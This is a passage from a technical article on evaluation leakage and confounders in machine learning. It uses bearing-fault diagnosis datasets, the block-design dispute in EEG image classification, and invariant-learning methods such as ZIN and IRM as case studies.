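|---|---|---|
| By segment | Recordings and bearings | Any peculiarity of a recording or a bearing |
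| By operating condition | Bearings | The signature of each bearing, if it survives a change of load or speed |
| By bearing | Neither | Only what several bearings with the same label have in common |

Splitting by segment is even worse when the segments overlap. *Neural Factorization-based Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2025) uses segments of 1,024 values, each overlapping the next by half, and keeps 20% of them for testing. A segment's two neighbours together contain all of its values. If the split is random, both neighbours of a test segment would be in the training data about 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and the model would already have trained on every value in that segment.

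How the data are split can matter more than anything else in an experiment. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) used one model and one set of bearing recordings and varied only how the recordings were split. Accuracy changed by about 78 percentage points. The highest score, 99.9%, came from a procedure that shuffled the individual readings before cutting them into segments, so each segment mixed readings from unrelated moments.

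When data is split by operating condition, a model can still recognise the bearing instead of the fault. If the same damaged bearing ran at every load, the model can learn that bearing's signature at three loads and recognise it at the fourth. This kind of split looks much more sound because engineers do want a model that works at loads it has not encountered.

### A model that beats the theoretical limit

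Researchers at the Federal University of Santa Catarina in Brazil built an artificial example in which the best possible accuracy is known. It has 48 bearings, half of them faulty, with 40 samples each. Each sample consists of 51 numbers. Three are fault features, which average 1.5 for faulty bearings and 0 for healthy ones. The other 48 are identity features, one per bearing, with a value of about 8 for that bearing. Every feature has random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

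For a bearing that was not in the training data, only the three fault features are useful. The best rule takes their average and answers "faulty" if it is above 0.75, halfway between 0 and 1.5. Averaging three values reduces the noise to 1/√3, or about 0.58, so the threshold is 0.75/0.58 = 1.30 standard deviations from the average of either group. The accuracy is

Φ(1.5 · √3 / 2) = Φ(1.30) ≈ 0.903,

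where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies below z standard deviations above its mean. No model can do better than 90.3% on new bearings, except by luck.

The identity features are far easier to detect than signs of a fault. A threshold of 4 is four standard deviations from the bearing's own value, so a model can identify samples from bearing 17 almost without error. If bearing 17 was in the training data, identifying it is enough for the model to classify it as faulty or healthy.

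The researchers compared logistic regression, which adds up all 51 features with a weight for each, with a small decision tree that checks at most three features per sample. When the test samples came from bearings in the training data, accuracy rose above the 90.3% limit, which applies only to new bearings. Logistic regression also appeared to be the better model in this flawed test, because it has enough weights to memorise many bearings. The tree can't memorise as many, so it had to rely on the fault features as the number of bearings grew. With four or more training bearings, the tree was better on new ones, so the flawed test would have led someone to choose the wrong model.

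### One trained model, several test sets

Other researchers had already shown that scores fall when the bearings in the test are new. Wheat, Mohrenschildt and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, applied six methods to two datasets and found accuracy drops of over 40%, depending on the split. But changing the split usually changes the training data too. A model trained on fewer bearings has less variety to learn from, which alone could lower its score.

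The Santa Catarina researchers removed this objection by training a model once and changing only the test set. For the data from Paderborn University, they trained a convolutional network on some of the bearings, using three of the four operating conditions, 15 of the 20 repetitions of each measurement, and the first 75% of each recording. They could then test this same network on the rest of the recordings, on the unused repetitions, on the fourth condition, or on bearings it had never encountered. They designed similar tests for data from Case Western Reserve University and the University of Ottawa. These are the results when the network received the frequency spectrum of each segment:

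| Dataset | New bearings | Known bearings, new condition | Known bearings, new repetition | Rest of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western Reserve | 0.64 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Paderborn | 0.61 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ottawa | 0.90 | 0.94 | – | 1.00 |

The figures are AUCs averaged over fault types. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so an AUC of 0.64 is much worse than an accuracy of 0.64 would be. All the scores in a row come from the same training data, so a lack of variety in that data can't explain the differences between them.

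The difference between new and known bearings is smallest in the Ottawa data, probably for two reasons. First, the "new condition" there was a more severe stage of the same fault, and the researchers replaced only the severe cases in the test set, so many of its recordings still came from new bearings. Second, the Ottawa experimenters recorded each of their 20 bearings three times, when it was healthy, slightly damaged and badly damaged. Recognising one of these bearings therefore reveals what kind of fault it may have, but not whether it has one yet.

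The Case Western Reserve result needs more caution. Each network there learned from just three recordings, one for each type of fault, with all the faults the same size. Every fault in this dataset has its own bearing, so the new bearings also had faults of a different size. If a network failed on them, we can't tell from these data whether it had memorised the old bearings or whether a larger pit sounds different. The changes in load were also mild. Between the lightest and heaviest loads, the motor slowed by less than 4%, from 1,797 to 1,730 revolutions per minute.

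The network's internal activity suggests that it memorised individual bearings. The researchers examined a network trained on raw vibration signals from the smallest faults at one load. Its AUC was perfect for the same bearings at other loads, but on new bearings it was 0.95 for inner-race faults, 0.79 for ball faults and 0.54 for outer-race faults. Recordings of the same bearing produced nearly the same activity at every load. The units that most influenced the output behaved inconsistently for race faults in other bearings, which they wouldn't do if they responded to the damage itself.

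Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik (2026), in *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, found a similar pattern with other models. They used macro-F1, the average across classes of a score that penalises missed cases and false alarms. A perfect model scores 1. On the Case Western Reserve data, their best model scored 1.000 at a new load but only 0.512 on a new fault size. On new Paderborn bearings, the best score was 0.355, though the test contained only four bearings, one for each class.

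Their results also show that a known bearing is not always easy to recognise. When they held out one of Paderborn's operating conditions, the best score was 0.537, even though the bearings were the same as in training. They always held out the condition with the slowest shaft, whereas the Santa Catarina researchers averaged over different choices. A large change of speed apparently makes a bearing's signature harder to recognise, so a split by condition can be a fairly hard test on one dataset and a very easy one on another.

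One result doesn't fit this pattern. The Paderborn team, which published its data in 2016, reported 98.3% accuracy with separate bearings for training and testing, and a few later studies reported similarly strong results. The Santa Catarina researchers tried to reproduce these scores and could not, for reasons that are unclear.

### Which method is best?

Tests on known bearings also hide differences between methods. For Paderborn, the AUC on new bearings was 0.54 with the raw signal, 0.61 with the frequency spectrum and 0.77 with the envelope spectrum. On new repetitions from known bearings, all three scored above 0.98. That test alone gives no reason to use the envelope spectrum, although it removes much of what is specific to the assembly and keeps the rate of the strikes.

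In a separate comparison on new Case Western Reserve bearings, a random forest using standard engineering measurements had an AUC of 0.85, against 0.75 for the best version of the deep network. The forest also scored higher on a dataset from Hanoi, by 0.81 to 0.77, but the network scored higher on the Paderborn and Ottawa data. Large networks memorise well, so some of their reputation in this field may come from tests where memorising raises the score.

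A flawed test can inflate the accuracy of simple methods too. Matania, Cohen and colleagues gave two standard classifiers only four numbers per segment, such as the average and variance. When they split the segments randomly between training and test data, accuracy on the Case Western Reserve data was close to 90%. When they kept all recordings of the same fault on one side of the split, accuracy was lower than if the classifiers had always given the most common answer.

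### One pair of healthy bearings

The Case Western Reserve dataset is the most widely used in the field, but according to *Advancing machine fault diagnosis* (2025), a review of the methods, the dataset's makers did not create it for training and testing machine learning. They cut small pits into bearings with electric sparks and installed them in turn at the drive end and the fan end of a motor. Matania, Cohen and colleagues count 416 recordings but only 12 distinct faults. The dataset has a single pair of healthy bearings for comparison.

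Any split that puts healthy recordings in both the training and the test data has to use this pair of bearings in both. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) describes an earlier attempt by Hendriks and colleagues, who put faults of different sizes in the training and test data. Accuracy on seven classes fell from 95% with a split by load to 53% with the split by fault size. But they still had to divide the healthy recordings by load, so a model could recognise the healthy pair.

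Rosa and colleagues tried to solve this by replacing the seven classes with separate yes-or-no detectors for inner-race, outer-race and ball faults. A bearing counts as healthy if no detector responds, so they didn't need the healthy pair for training and used all its recordings for testing. This doesn't quite work either, because whenever the faulty bearing is at the fan end, the drive-end bearing is healthy, and they trained on its signal as an example without faults. The same healthy bearing therefore reappears in the test.

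The Santa Catarina group, to which two of these three researchers belong, later corrected this. They discarded the recordings in which both bearings were healthy, then used the remaining healthy signals from one end of the motor for training and those from the other end for testing. No bearing is now in both sets, but the end of the motor becomes a new confounder. If the healthy training signals come from the drive end, half of the drive-end signals in training are healthy and all of the fan-end signals are faulty. In the test set, all the healthy signals come from the fan end. A model that learned to tell the two ends apart would be misled, much as the press model was by speed, so its score may underestimate how well it detects faults.

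Even a perfect split would leave only one healthy bearing to learn from and one to test on, which is too few to show how often a model would raise a false alarm on others. This is a serious limitation because a maintenance manager mainly needs to know whether a bearing is healthy. As Matania, Cohen and colleagues point out, the manager will probably replace the whole bearing whichever part is damaged.

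### How common the error is

The Santa Catarina researchers checked 18 papers from 2025 that trained and tested models on bearing data. They took ten at random from search results for one leading journal, *Mechanical Systems and Signal Processing*, and the other eight from elsewhere. Eight papers used a random split, nine split by condition, and one gave no details. None reported a split by bearing. Sixteen of the 18 reported scores of at least 98%, including five that reported 100%.

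The sample is small, and the eight papers from elsewhere were not chosen at random. Wheat and colleagues were more cautious about 55 earlier studies of the Paderborn data. They identified ten as likely to be affected and only six as handling the problem properly, which leaves 39 in neither group.

*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) still splits three bearing datasets 6:2:2, with the same mix of classes in each part, and describes no separation by bearing. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) reports finding overlapping segments on both sides of its split during an audit. It switched to testing on a load or speed absent from training, which it calls "substantially harder and more realistic". On the Case Western Reserve data, the new training and test sets still contain the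 same bearings.

Other studies separate the bearings for the final test but not for the checks made during training. *When Linear RUL Labels Disagree with Vibration Degradation* (2026), which predicts how long a bearing will last, reserves one bearing in five for testing at each operating condition. It uses random segments from the other four to decide when to stop training, and acknowledges that this check is optimistic. The final score still comes from unseen bearings, but training may stop at a model that recognises bearings better than it judges their wear.

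### What a split by bearing catches, and what it misses

A split by bearing is a group-wise split. Its great advantage is that it requires no list of confounders, only a record of which bearing each recording came from. A model may recognise a bearing by a scratch, a loose mount or the temperature on the day of the recording, but if the peculiarity is confined to that bearing's recordings, it can't help the model diagnose another bearing.

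Factories often lack even that, because they store data by sensor position. The Santa Catarina researchers suggest keeping all recordings from one sensor together instead. A sensor picks up vibration from neighbouring bearings, so it is safer to group nearby sensors, or to hold out whole machines if the model must work on new ones.

The split measures the problem without correcting the model, but training on more bearings did help. In all four datasets, scores on new bearings rose with the number of bearings in the training data. For the Ottawa data, the researchers kept the total number of training samples the same, so the improvement there came from the variety of bearings rather than from more data. A team with a limited budget should therefore record more bearings, even if it can make fewer recordings of each.

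When a test contains few bearings, its result also depends heavily on which ones they are. Over 100 different splits of the Paderborn bearings, the best model's AUC averaged 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so a single split could have made the model look excellent or barely better than guessing.

A split by bearing misses any confounder that all bearings with the same label share. If every faulty recording contained electrical interference that the healthy ones lacked, a model could use it just as well on new bearings, and the score would stay high. Such a test would also miss the springs in the metal press, because all six defective runs had them. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026), which keeps all stages of an Ottawa bearing on the same side of the split, notes that the type of fault in those data still correlates with the manufacturer. A model could therefore infer a new bearing's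 fault from its make. This may have contributed to the high scores on the Ottawa data, although the variety of the recordings is another possible reason.

In the Hanoi data, the shape and size of the bearings change along with their identity. A low score on new bearings may mean that the model memorised the old ones, or that it doesn't generalise to a different size.

A negative control like the one for the gas sensors could reveal some of what the split misses. A damaged race produces no strikes while the shaft stands still, so experimenters could record a few seconds with the motor's electronics switched on before the shaft starts to turn. If a classifier can identify the faulty bearings from those seconds, it must be using interference or some other trace of how the recordings were made.

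## Brain recordings: a dispute over blocks of images

In one widely used set of brain recordings, each label is tied to a particular half-minute, much as each label in most bearing data is tied to a few particular parts. This is because every viewer saw the pictures one category at a time, with all the German shepherds in one stretch, for example, and all the grand pianos in another. Since 2018, two groups of researchers have disagreed about whether networks trained on these recordings recognise what a person was looking at or only when the signal was recorded.

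### Forty classes in forty blocks

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp through electrodes. These voltages are tiny, and they come from muscles, eye movements and the skin as well as from the brain. The brain's response to a single picture is weak compared with the rest of the signal, so researchers often average many recordings to detect it.

Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification*, tried to identify the class of a picture from a single half-second brain recording. They showed six people 2,000 photographs, 50 from each of 40 classes. They showed each class as an unbroken 25-second block, with half a second per photograph, then left the screen blank for ten seconds before the next class. The viewers could rest after every ten classes. Their network classified 82.9% of the test recordings correctly,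 compared with 2.5% for guessing. The best earlier result they cited was 29%, with only 12 classes.

They divided the data by photograph, using 80% for training, and kept all six viewers' recordings of a photograph on the same side of the split. This is a group-wise split, but it doesn't keep recordings from the same block together. About 40 of the 50 photographs in each block were in the training data, so for nearly every test recording, the network had trained on a recording with the same label that the same person produced half a second earlier or later.

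### Recognising the moment

EEG readings taken within a few seconds of each other are more alike than readings taken ten minutes apart, whatever the person is looking at. This temporal correlation comes partly from slow voltage drift, like the drift of gas sensors, and partly from changes in the person, who may become tired or tense.

Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, tested whether the original network needed the response to the picture. They gave it one reading per electrode, taken at a random moment while the photograph was on the screen, and it still scored 92.9%. The response to a picture unfolds over several hundred milliseconds, so one random instant should reveal little about it. Drift hardly changes in half a second, so a reading from any instant would capture it.

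The original paper described a filter that kept only waves between 14 and 71 Hz, which would have removed the drift. When Li and colleagues asked about it, the original team replied by email that the description was a misprint and they had not used this filter. Removing everything below 14 Hz lowered the network's accuracy from about 93% to 32.4%.

Li, Johansen and colleagues also recorded six new viewers for *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, the published version of the criticism. Each viewer saw the same 2,000 photographs in blocks and again in random order. The researchers labelled the random-order recordings in two ways, by the class of the picture and by the number of the block. Under the second scheme, all 50 pictures in the first block had label 1, whatever they showed, all 50 in the second had label 2, and so on. These arbitrary block labels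 contain no information about the class, so a network can learn them only from the time of the recording.

The table shows averages over the six viewers, calculated from the individual results in Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues' *Confounds in the Data*, a follow-up from the same group. Chance is 2.5% throughout.

| Order of pictures and type of label | Original network, no filter | Original network, 14–71 Hz | Convolutional network, no filter | Convolutional network, 14–71 Hz |
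|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, class of picture | 72% | 16% | 89% | 53% |
| Random order, class of picture | 1% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Random order, number of block | 86% | 17% | 99% | 53% |

The last column is the most damaging to the original experiment. After filtering, the convolutional network identified blocks of mixed pictures in these recordings exactly as well as blocks of a single class.

The same column shows that filtering does not remove the confounder. A filter removes slow waves, but the strength of fast waves can change slowly. If a viewer gradually tenses their jaw, for example, the muscles add more fast activity to later recordings than to earlier ones.

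Another test separated the class from the time. Five viewers saw the blocks in two runs with the same order of classes, and one of them also had a third run with a different order. For this viewer, a simple method that compares each recording with its nearest neighbours in the training data scored 33% on unfiltered data when trained on one run and tested on another with the same order. When the order differed, it scored 6% to 7%, and most other methods were close to chance. The viewer, the cap and the photographs were the same, so the 33% must have come mostly from the time since the start of the run. Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues write in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* that "the EEG signal encodes a clock". The comparison would be better with more than one person.

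Li and colleagues also trained on five of the original viewers and tested on the sixth, which lowered accuracy to about chance. This is weaker evidence, because EEGs differ so much between people that a network could fail on a new person even if it had learned a real response to the pictures.

The original team had also used their network's outputs to build an image classifier "driven" by brain signals. Li and colleagues replaced those outputs with random numbers that were similar within each class. Their classifier sorted pictures from 30 other classes with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.9% without the random numbers. Good performance on this task is therefore not evidence that the brain signals contributed.

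### The original team's reply

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020) accept in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* that drift had inflated the 82.9% accuracy. They argue that much of the accuracy persists after proper filtering and that temporal correlation explains little of what remains.

When they kept only waves between 55 and 95 Hz, the original network scored 21.8% on the original recordings, and a newer one, EEG-ChannelNet, scored 48.8%. They argue that such fast waves are unlikely to carry a correlation that lasts for minutes, and that other research links these frequencies to attention and visual processing. As already mentioned, the strength of fast waves can change slowly, which weakens the first argument.

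Palazzo and colleagues' second piece of evidence comes from the ten-second blank screens. If a network relies on when a signal was recorded, it should assign a blank period to the class shown just before or just after it. They ran their trained networks on 5,184 half-second segments recorded during blank screens and counted either class as correct, so chance was 5%. The networks scored between 3.8% and 9.1%.

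This is a negative control on the original recordings, with the original viewers and breaks, and it is the best evidence in the reply. A slow drift that let a network score 48.8% on the pictures should not disappear as soon as the screen goes blank. However, the networks were trained only on recordings of people looking at pictures. A blank screen changes the EEG in many ways, so a network's output may be almost arbitrary even if the drift is still there. To measure the correlation directly, one could train a new network on the first half of each blank period and test whether it can identify which period each second half comes from.

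Palazzo and colleagues also suggest that temporal correlation lasts for seconds rather than minutes, which would limit its effect. But a few seconds is long enough to affect results with their split, because the nearest training recording is usually only half a second away. Such a correlation should also appear at the edges of the blank periods. The published scores average over all ten seconds of each blank period, so separate scores for the first and last second would be more informative.

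Finally, they repeated the random-order experiment with six people and 25 photographs per class. With the class as the label, all their networks were at chance, as in the critics' experiment. With the number of the block as the label, the results were very different:

| Recordings | Network | Training data | Blocks, class of picture | Random order, number of block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Convolutional | One viewer at a time | 53.4% | 53.3% |
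| Palazzo and colleagues | Convolutional | One viewer at a time | 33.5% | 19.6% |
| Palazzo and colleagues | Convolutional | All viewers together | 26.9% | 15.5% |
| Palazzo and colleagues | EEG-ChannelNet | All viewers together | 40.5% | 15.8% |

All these results use waves between about 14 and 70 Hz. On the reply's data, EEG-ChannelNet scored 25 percentage points higher with blocks of a single class than with blocks of mixed pictures, and Palazzo and colleagues attribute the difference to the brain's response to the pictures. Their evidence may be slightly stronger than they state, because they compare the block scores with a chance level of 2.5%. Dividing 1,000 photographs into blocks of 50 makes 20 blocks, so chance should be 5% if each block had one label.

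The 25 points could also reflect differences between the two columns other than the arrangement of the pictures. The original viewers saw ten classes in each of four sessions and rested in between. A network that recognised only the session could rule out 30 of the 40 classes and score 10% by guessing among the rest. The random-order repeat took place in one session, so recognising the session could not help identify the class. The repeat also provided half as many recordings for training.

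Palazzo and colleagues also argue that training on all viewers together, as the original study did, weakens the confounder because each person's signal drifts differently. The convolutional network's results fit this argument, but EEG-ChannelNet's do not. Its score for predicting the block number rose from 8.9% when trained on one viewer at a time to 15.8% when trained on all of them. A large network might learn each viewer's drift separately, since people can be identified from their EEGs with high accuracy.

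### Were the critics' viewers paying attention?

The reply also offers an explanation for the critics' results. Each of Li and colleagues' runs of 2,000 photographs lasted over 23 minutes, and they reported no breaks within a run. According to Palazzo and colleagues, attention can decline measurably after as little as eight minutes of a dull task, and standard advice is to rest every five to seven minutes. Daydreaming viewers respond weakly to the pictures, which leaves mostly slow changes for a network to learn. The original team had used an eye tracker to discard recordings in which people looked away, and the critics did not report using one.

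Random order may weaken the response too. With half a second per picture and no pause, the brain is still processing one picture when the next appears. Someone who sees 50 dogs in a row is also more likely to think "dog" than someone who sees a dog between a piano and a pizza. If random order does weaken the response, chance-level accuracy in that order would not prove that the accuracy in blocks came from drift.

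To support this, Palazzo and colleagues compare how far the convolutional network exceeded chance in experiments of different lengths: 4.4 percentage points for about four minutes, 17.1 for 11 minutes, 50.3 for 23 minutes and 61.9 for 28 minutes. They ran the two shorter experiments, and their critics ran the two longer ones. The 4.4-point figure comes from the blank screens, and the 61.9-point figure from video clips with only 12 labels. Length is therefore confounded with the laboratory, the equipment and the task. The four-minute length also excludes the blank screens, which the other lengths include; with them, an original session lasted nearly six minutes.

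The critics' later work partly supports the concern about attention. In a pilot run for *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, the viewer reported that the rapid pictures were difficult and tedious to follow. Ahmed and colleagues therefore showed each picture for two seconds, followed by a one-second pause. One man viewed 40,000 photographs in random order, 1,000 per class, in ten sessions over about half a year. In each of the 100 runs, the average signal showed a clear response when a picture appeared. This response confirms that he was looking at the screen, but not that he was thinking about what he saw.

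Even with 20 times as many pictures per class as before, the best network, EEGNet, reached only 7.0% accuracy. The original network scored 2.2% and EEG-ChannelNet 2.5%, both no better than guessing. Accuracy stopped improving after about half the data, so more data would probably not have helped these methods much.

Bharadwaj, Wilbur and Siskind answered the argument about attention more directly in *Still an Ineffective Method With Supertrials/ERPs* (2023). They averaged several recordings of the same class before training and testing. If the noise is independent between recordings, an average of 20 has less than a quarter of the noise of a single recording. On the 40,000 recordings, averages of 20 raised EEGNet's accuracy to 17.5%. On the critics' earlier recordings, from the 23-minute runs, averages of about five raised several methods above chance. EEG-ChannelNet remained at chance on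 both sets of recordings.

So the viewers in the long runs were still responding to the pictures, which contradicts the strongest version of the reply's argument. Their responses may have been weaker than those of rested viewers, and averaging doesn't rule this out, but attention is hard to accept as the explanation for such a large gap. If the 48.8% came from the pictures alone, a single half-second recording in a block would have to reveal the class more clearly than an average of 20 recordings in random order. Blocks may strengthen the response, but probably not that much. Most of the 48.8% more likely comes from the time of the recording.

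### An experiment that could settle it

The original recordings are public, but they cannot be used to settle the question. Each viewer saw each class in only one block, so class and time coincide perfectly, as speed and defect do in the confounded training runs of the metal press. Filters and better networks don't change this. Each group had to make new recordings to separate class from time, and these also differed in viewers, equipment and session length. The groups disagree about which of these changes explains the different results.

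Access to the other side's data did not help much either. When Palazzo and colleagues wrote their reply, they had the critics' raw signals but could not tell which experiment each file belonged to. They did not have the critics' code, so they had to write their own version of the convolutional network. The critics had the original code and data, but these did not match the published description of the filtering, and only the emails explained the mismatch.

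A better experiment would keep all the features described as essential in the reply: short sessions, rests, an eye tracker and blocks of a single class. It would divide the 50 photographs of each class into five blocks of ten and spread them across the sessions in random order. It would take no longer than the original if the pauses lasted two seconds instead of ten. The researchers would train on four blocks of each class and test on the fifth, then repeat this until every block had been used for testing.

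If the network detected a real response to the class, accuracy should stay well above chance, because a viewer would still see ten dogs in a row. If it relied on the time of the recording, accuracy should fall to about 2.5%, because the nearest training recordings would usually belong to other classes. The critics' comparison of runs with different orders came close to this test, but it involved one viewer and long runs, so the objection about attention applies to it.

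Random order alone is a less decisive test. Accuracy above chance in a properly randomised experiment is good evidence of a response to the pictures, but accuracy at chance fits both explanations, because the response may be absent or too weak for the network to find.

Researchers could run a weaker test on the existing recordings by training a network on the first 25 pictures of each block, testing it on the last five, and comparing its accuracy with the result from a random split of the same size. The response to a picture should depend little on the time since the last training recording, so a large drop in accuracy would point to temporal correlation. A small drop would not rule out a change that lasts for the whole block.

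### What later studies did with the recordings

Ahmed and colleagues list 21 later works that used the original recordings, often claiming even higher accuracy. They also warn that others may train classifiers on published data that researchers recorded in blocks for other, legitimate purposes. Li and colleagues examined 122 recent papers on EEG classification and found similar problems in a significant fraction.

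Recording each person twice does not solve the problem if the classes appear in the same order both times. One later team trained on one session and tested on another, but kept the same class order in both, so the time since the start of the session still predicted the class.

The problem also affects research that uses EEG to work out which of several voices a person is listening to. Neural networks scored much lower on a 2025 dataset recorded without blocks than on earlier datasets recorded with them.

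## Why the list of confounders is incomplete before deployment

In the original brain recordings, the class of the picture and the time are perfectly correlated. Even in a dataset where two possible clues don't always match, two different situations can still produce exactly the same recordings.

### Two factories with the same data

Suppose a factory records 5,000 motors a week for two weeks, and half of them are faulty. Each recording may contain a click, a hum, both or neither. A sound "matches" the label if it is present in a faulty motor or absent from a good one. The 10,000 recordings divide as follows:

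| Click matches the label | Hum matches the label | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6,375 |
| Yes | No | 1,125 |
| No | Yes | 2,125 |
| No | No | 375 |

In factory A, the fault causes the click, which matches 75% of the labels in both weeks. The hum comes from a noisy power supply that technicians happened to use when testing most of the faulty motors. It matches 80% of the labels in the first week and 90% in the second. In factory B, the fault causes the hum, which matches 85% of the labels in both weeks. The click comes from a loose clamp and matches 80% of the labels in the first week and 70% in the second. For a given label and week, the two sounds occur independently.

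Both factories produce the table above. Over the two weeks, the click matches 75% of the labels and the hum 85%, so both match for 0.75 × 0.85 × 10,000 = 6,375 motors. A method that receives only the sounds and labels gets the same input from both factories, so it must give the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a method that picks the click with probability p is right with probability p in factory A and 1 − p in factory B. More recordings don't help either, because the proportions stay the same.

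With ordinary training, the model would learn to rely on the hum. When the two sounds disagree, the hum matches the label in 2,125 of 3,250 cases, so the most accurate rule is to always follow the hum, which gives 85% accuracy. This is the right rule for factory B. In factory A, accuracy would fall to 10% if the factory changed its power supplies and the hum then matched only 10% of the labels. An attribution would correctly show that the model relies on the hum in both factories.

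These proportions come from *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022), which also proves that for any data of this kind that mix several sets of circumstances, another process with different real features could have produced the same data. *ZIN* defines the real features as direct causes of the label, whereas here the label, a motor fault, causes the sound. The example works in either direction because its probabilities are symmetric.

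### What a record of the circumstances adds

Anyone who knew the week of each recording could tell the factories apart. In factory A, only the hum's match rate changes between the two weeks, and in factory B, only the click's does. Researchers call sets of circumstances like these weeks "environments", and invariant learning looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them.

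Lin and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits in two colours. In one dataset the digit's shape determined the label, apart from some noise, and in the other the colour did. In each dataset, the misleading feature matched the label in most training images but in only 10% of test images.

| Method | Knows the environments | Test accuracy, shape is real | Test accuracy, colour is real |
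|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF, which learns from another model's mistakes | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL, which guesses the environments | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, an invariant learning method | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Each method that was not given the environments did badly on one of the datasets. EIIL would have looked successful if the researchers had tested it only on the first dataset.

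Several later methods also try to infer the environments. *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) presents one, but states that finding suitable environments is impossible without extra knowledge of what causes what. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) gives an example in which a misleading part of a graph has a strength of 0.1 in one environment and 0.3 in another, while the real part has a strength of 0.2 in both. In the pooled data, both parts have a strength of 0.2. Two methods that infer environments did worse than ordinary training.

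A full list of environments isn't always necessary. Lin and colleagues' own method uses other recorded information, such as the time or place, to divide the data. This information has to meet two conditions:

1. Once the real features are known, it adds nothing about the label.
2. For every misleading feature, some division of the data based on it changes how that feature relates to the label.

One test of this method used photographs of faces, where gender misleadingly predicted whether a person was smiling. Without the gender labels, the method could use up to seven other annotations, such as "young" or "eyeglasses". Its worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with all seven. IRM reached 75.0% using the gender labels. A log can therefore help with a confounder it doesn't contain, provided it contains related variables.

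The first condition is easy to violate in sensor data. The gases were recorded in batches, so the date nearly determines which gas was present. The date would therefore add information about the label unless the sensors already identified every gas perfectly.

Even known environments are useless if they are too similar. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure their diversity by γ, the size of the differences between environments in the misleading features. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the real features. In one of their models, the number of recordings needed per environment is proportional to

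1 / (number of environments × γ²).

Doubling the number of environments halves the recordings needed from each, so the total stays the same, but doubling their diversity cuts the total to a quarter. The differences between environments must also affect every misleading feature. For example, we can't learn how a model depends on a sensor's brand from ten factories that all use the same one.

### Equally accurate models

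In the factory example, the hum gives higher accuracy than the click, so training favours it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. In one of their examples, a skin-lesion network relied on ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so ignoring them would have lowered the test score.

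Their main concern is a different problem, underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that have similar accuracy on ordinary test data but behave differently on other data. One of these models may rely on the real signal and another on a shortcut, and nothing in the procedure favours either. Even the random seed, which sets the network's starting values, can determine which one it returns.

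The confounded press runs may be an example. The five networks that Kraus and colleagues trained without a mask did almost equally well in training but differed widely in the test, although ordinary training noise may explain some of the variation in test results.

D'Amour and colleagues train copies of a model that differ only in arbitrary choices, then compare them on stress tests. These tests compare subgroups, change the source of the data, or alter single inputs. Large differences between the copies show that the training data did not determine how the model should behave. The copies can also be compared on new, unlabeled recordings, without a theory of what the confounder is. But if all the copies use the same shortcut, they will agree and still be wrong.

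### Conditions that nobody logged, varied or could foresee

All these methods need some record of how the data were produced, and such records are incomplete. The gas recordings at least had the time in their file names, but many conditions are not recorded at all. A log may include a machine's number but not who mounted the sensor on it, or how tightly.

Other conditions never vary during data collection. If every recording comes from one sensor, no statistic can link the sensor to the label, but the model can still depend on that sensor. Suppose normal parts produce a peak of about 400 on it, and the model has learned to classify anything above 420 as defective. If a replacement sensor reads 10% higher, normal parts will peak at about 440 and the model will classify them as defective.

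The old sensor was equally common under both labels, so strictly it wasn't a confounder, but it can become one later. Suppose the factory replaces the sensor after a bad month, then retrains the model on 1,000 parts from each sensor. If 300 parts from the old sensor and 20 from the new one are defective, the probability of a defect is 0.16 across all the parts but 0.30 for those from the old sensor, so recognising the old sensor helps the model predict defects. A list of confounders that was complete for the first model would now be missing the old sensor, even though nobody had made a mistake.

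### The arithmetic of crossing

Suppose the engineers do list ten conditions, each with only two values, such as old or new oil. Recording every combination just once would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs for each label, or 2,048 for normal and defective parts together. At the average length of a run in the press data, that is about 48 hours of pressing. If each change of conditions took half an hour, the changes alone would take 128 eight-hour days. An eleventh condition would double all these figures.

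Even a large dataset can lack some combinations of confounders. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) used 8,000 training pictures of cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. The expected number of pictures in which all four shortcuts pointed to the wrong animal is 8,000 × 0.05⁴ = 0.05, so the training data probably contained none.

Some experimental designs need far fewer runs. A Plackett–Burman design, for example, fits ten two-valued conditions and the label into 12 runs. Each condition takes each of its values in three of the six normal runs and three of the six defective ones, so no single condition predicts the label. But for any two of the ten conditions, a rule based only on whether their values are the same or different gets 8 of the 12 runs right, and a network could easily learn such a rule. The design still achieves a lot with 12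 runs, but it balances only the conditions on the list. Doing the runs in random order also gives some protection against drift that nobody has thought of.

### A study that had a list

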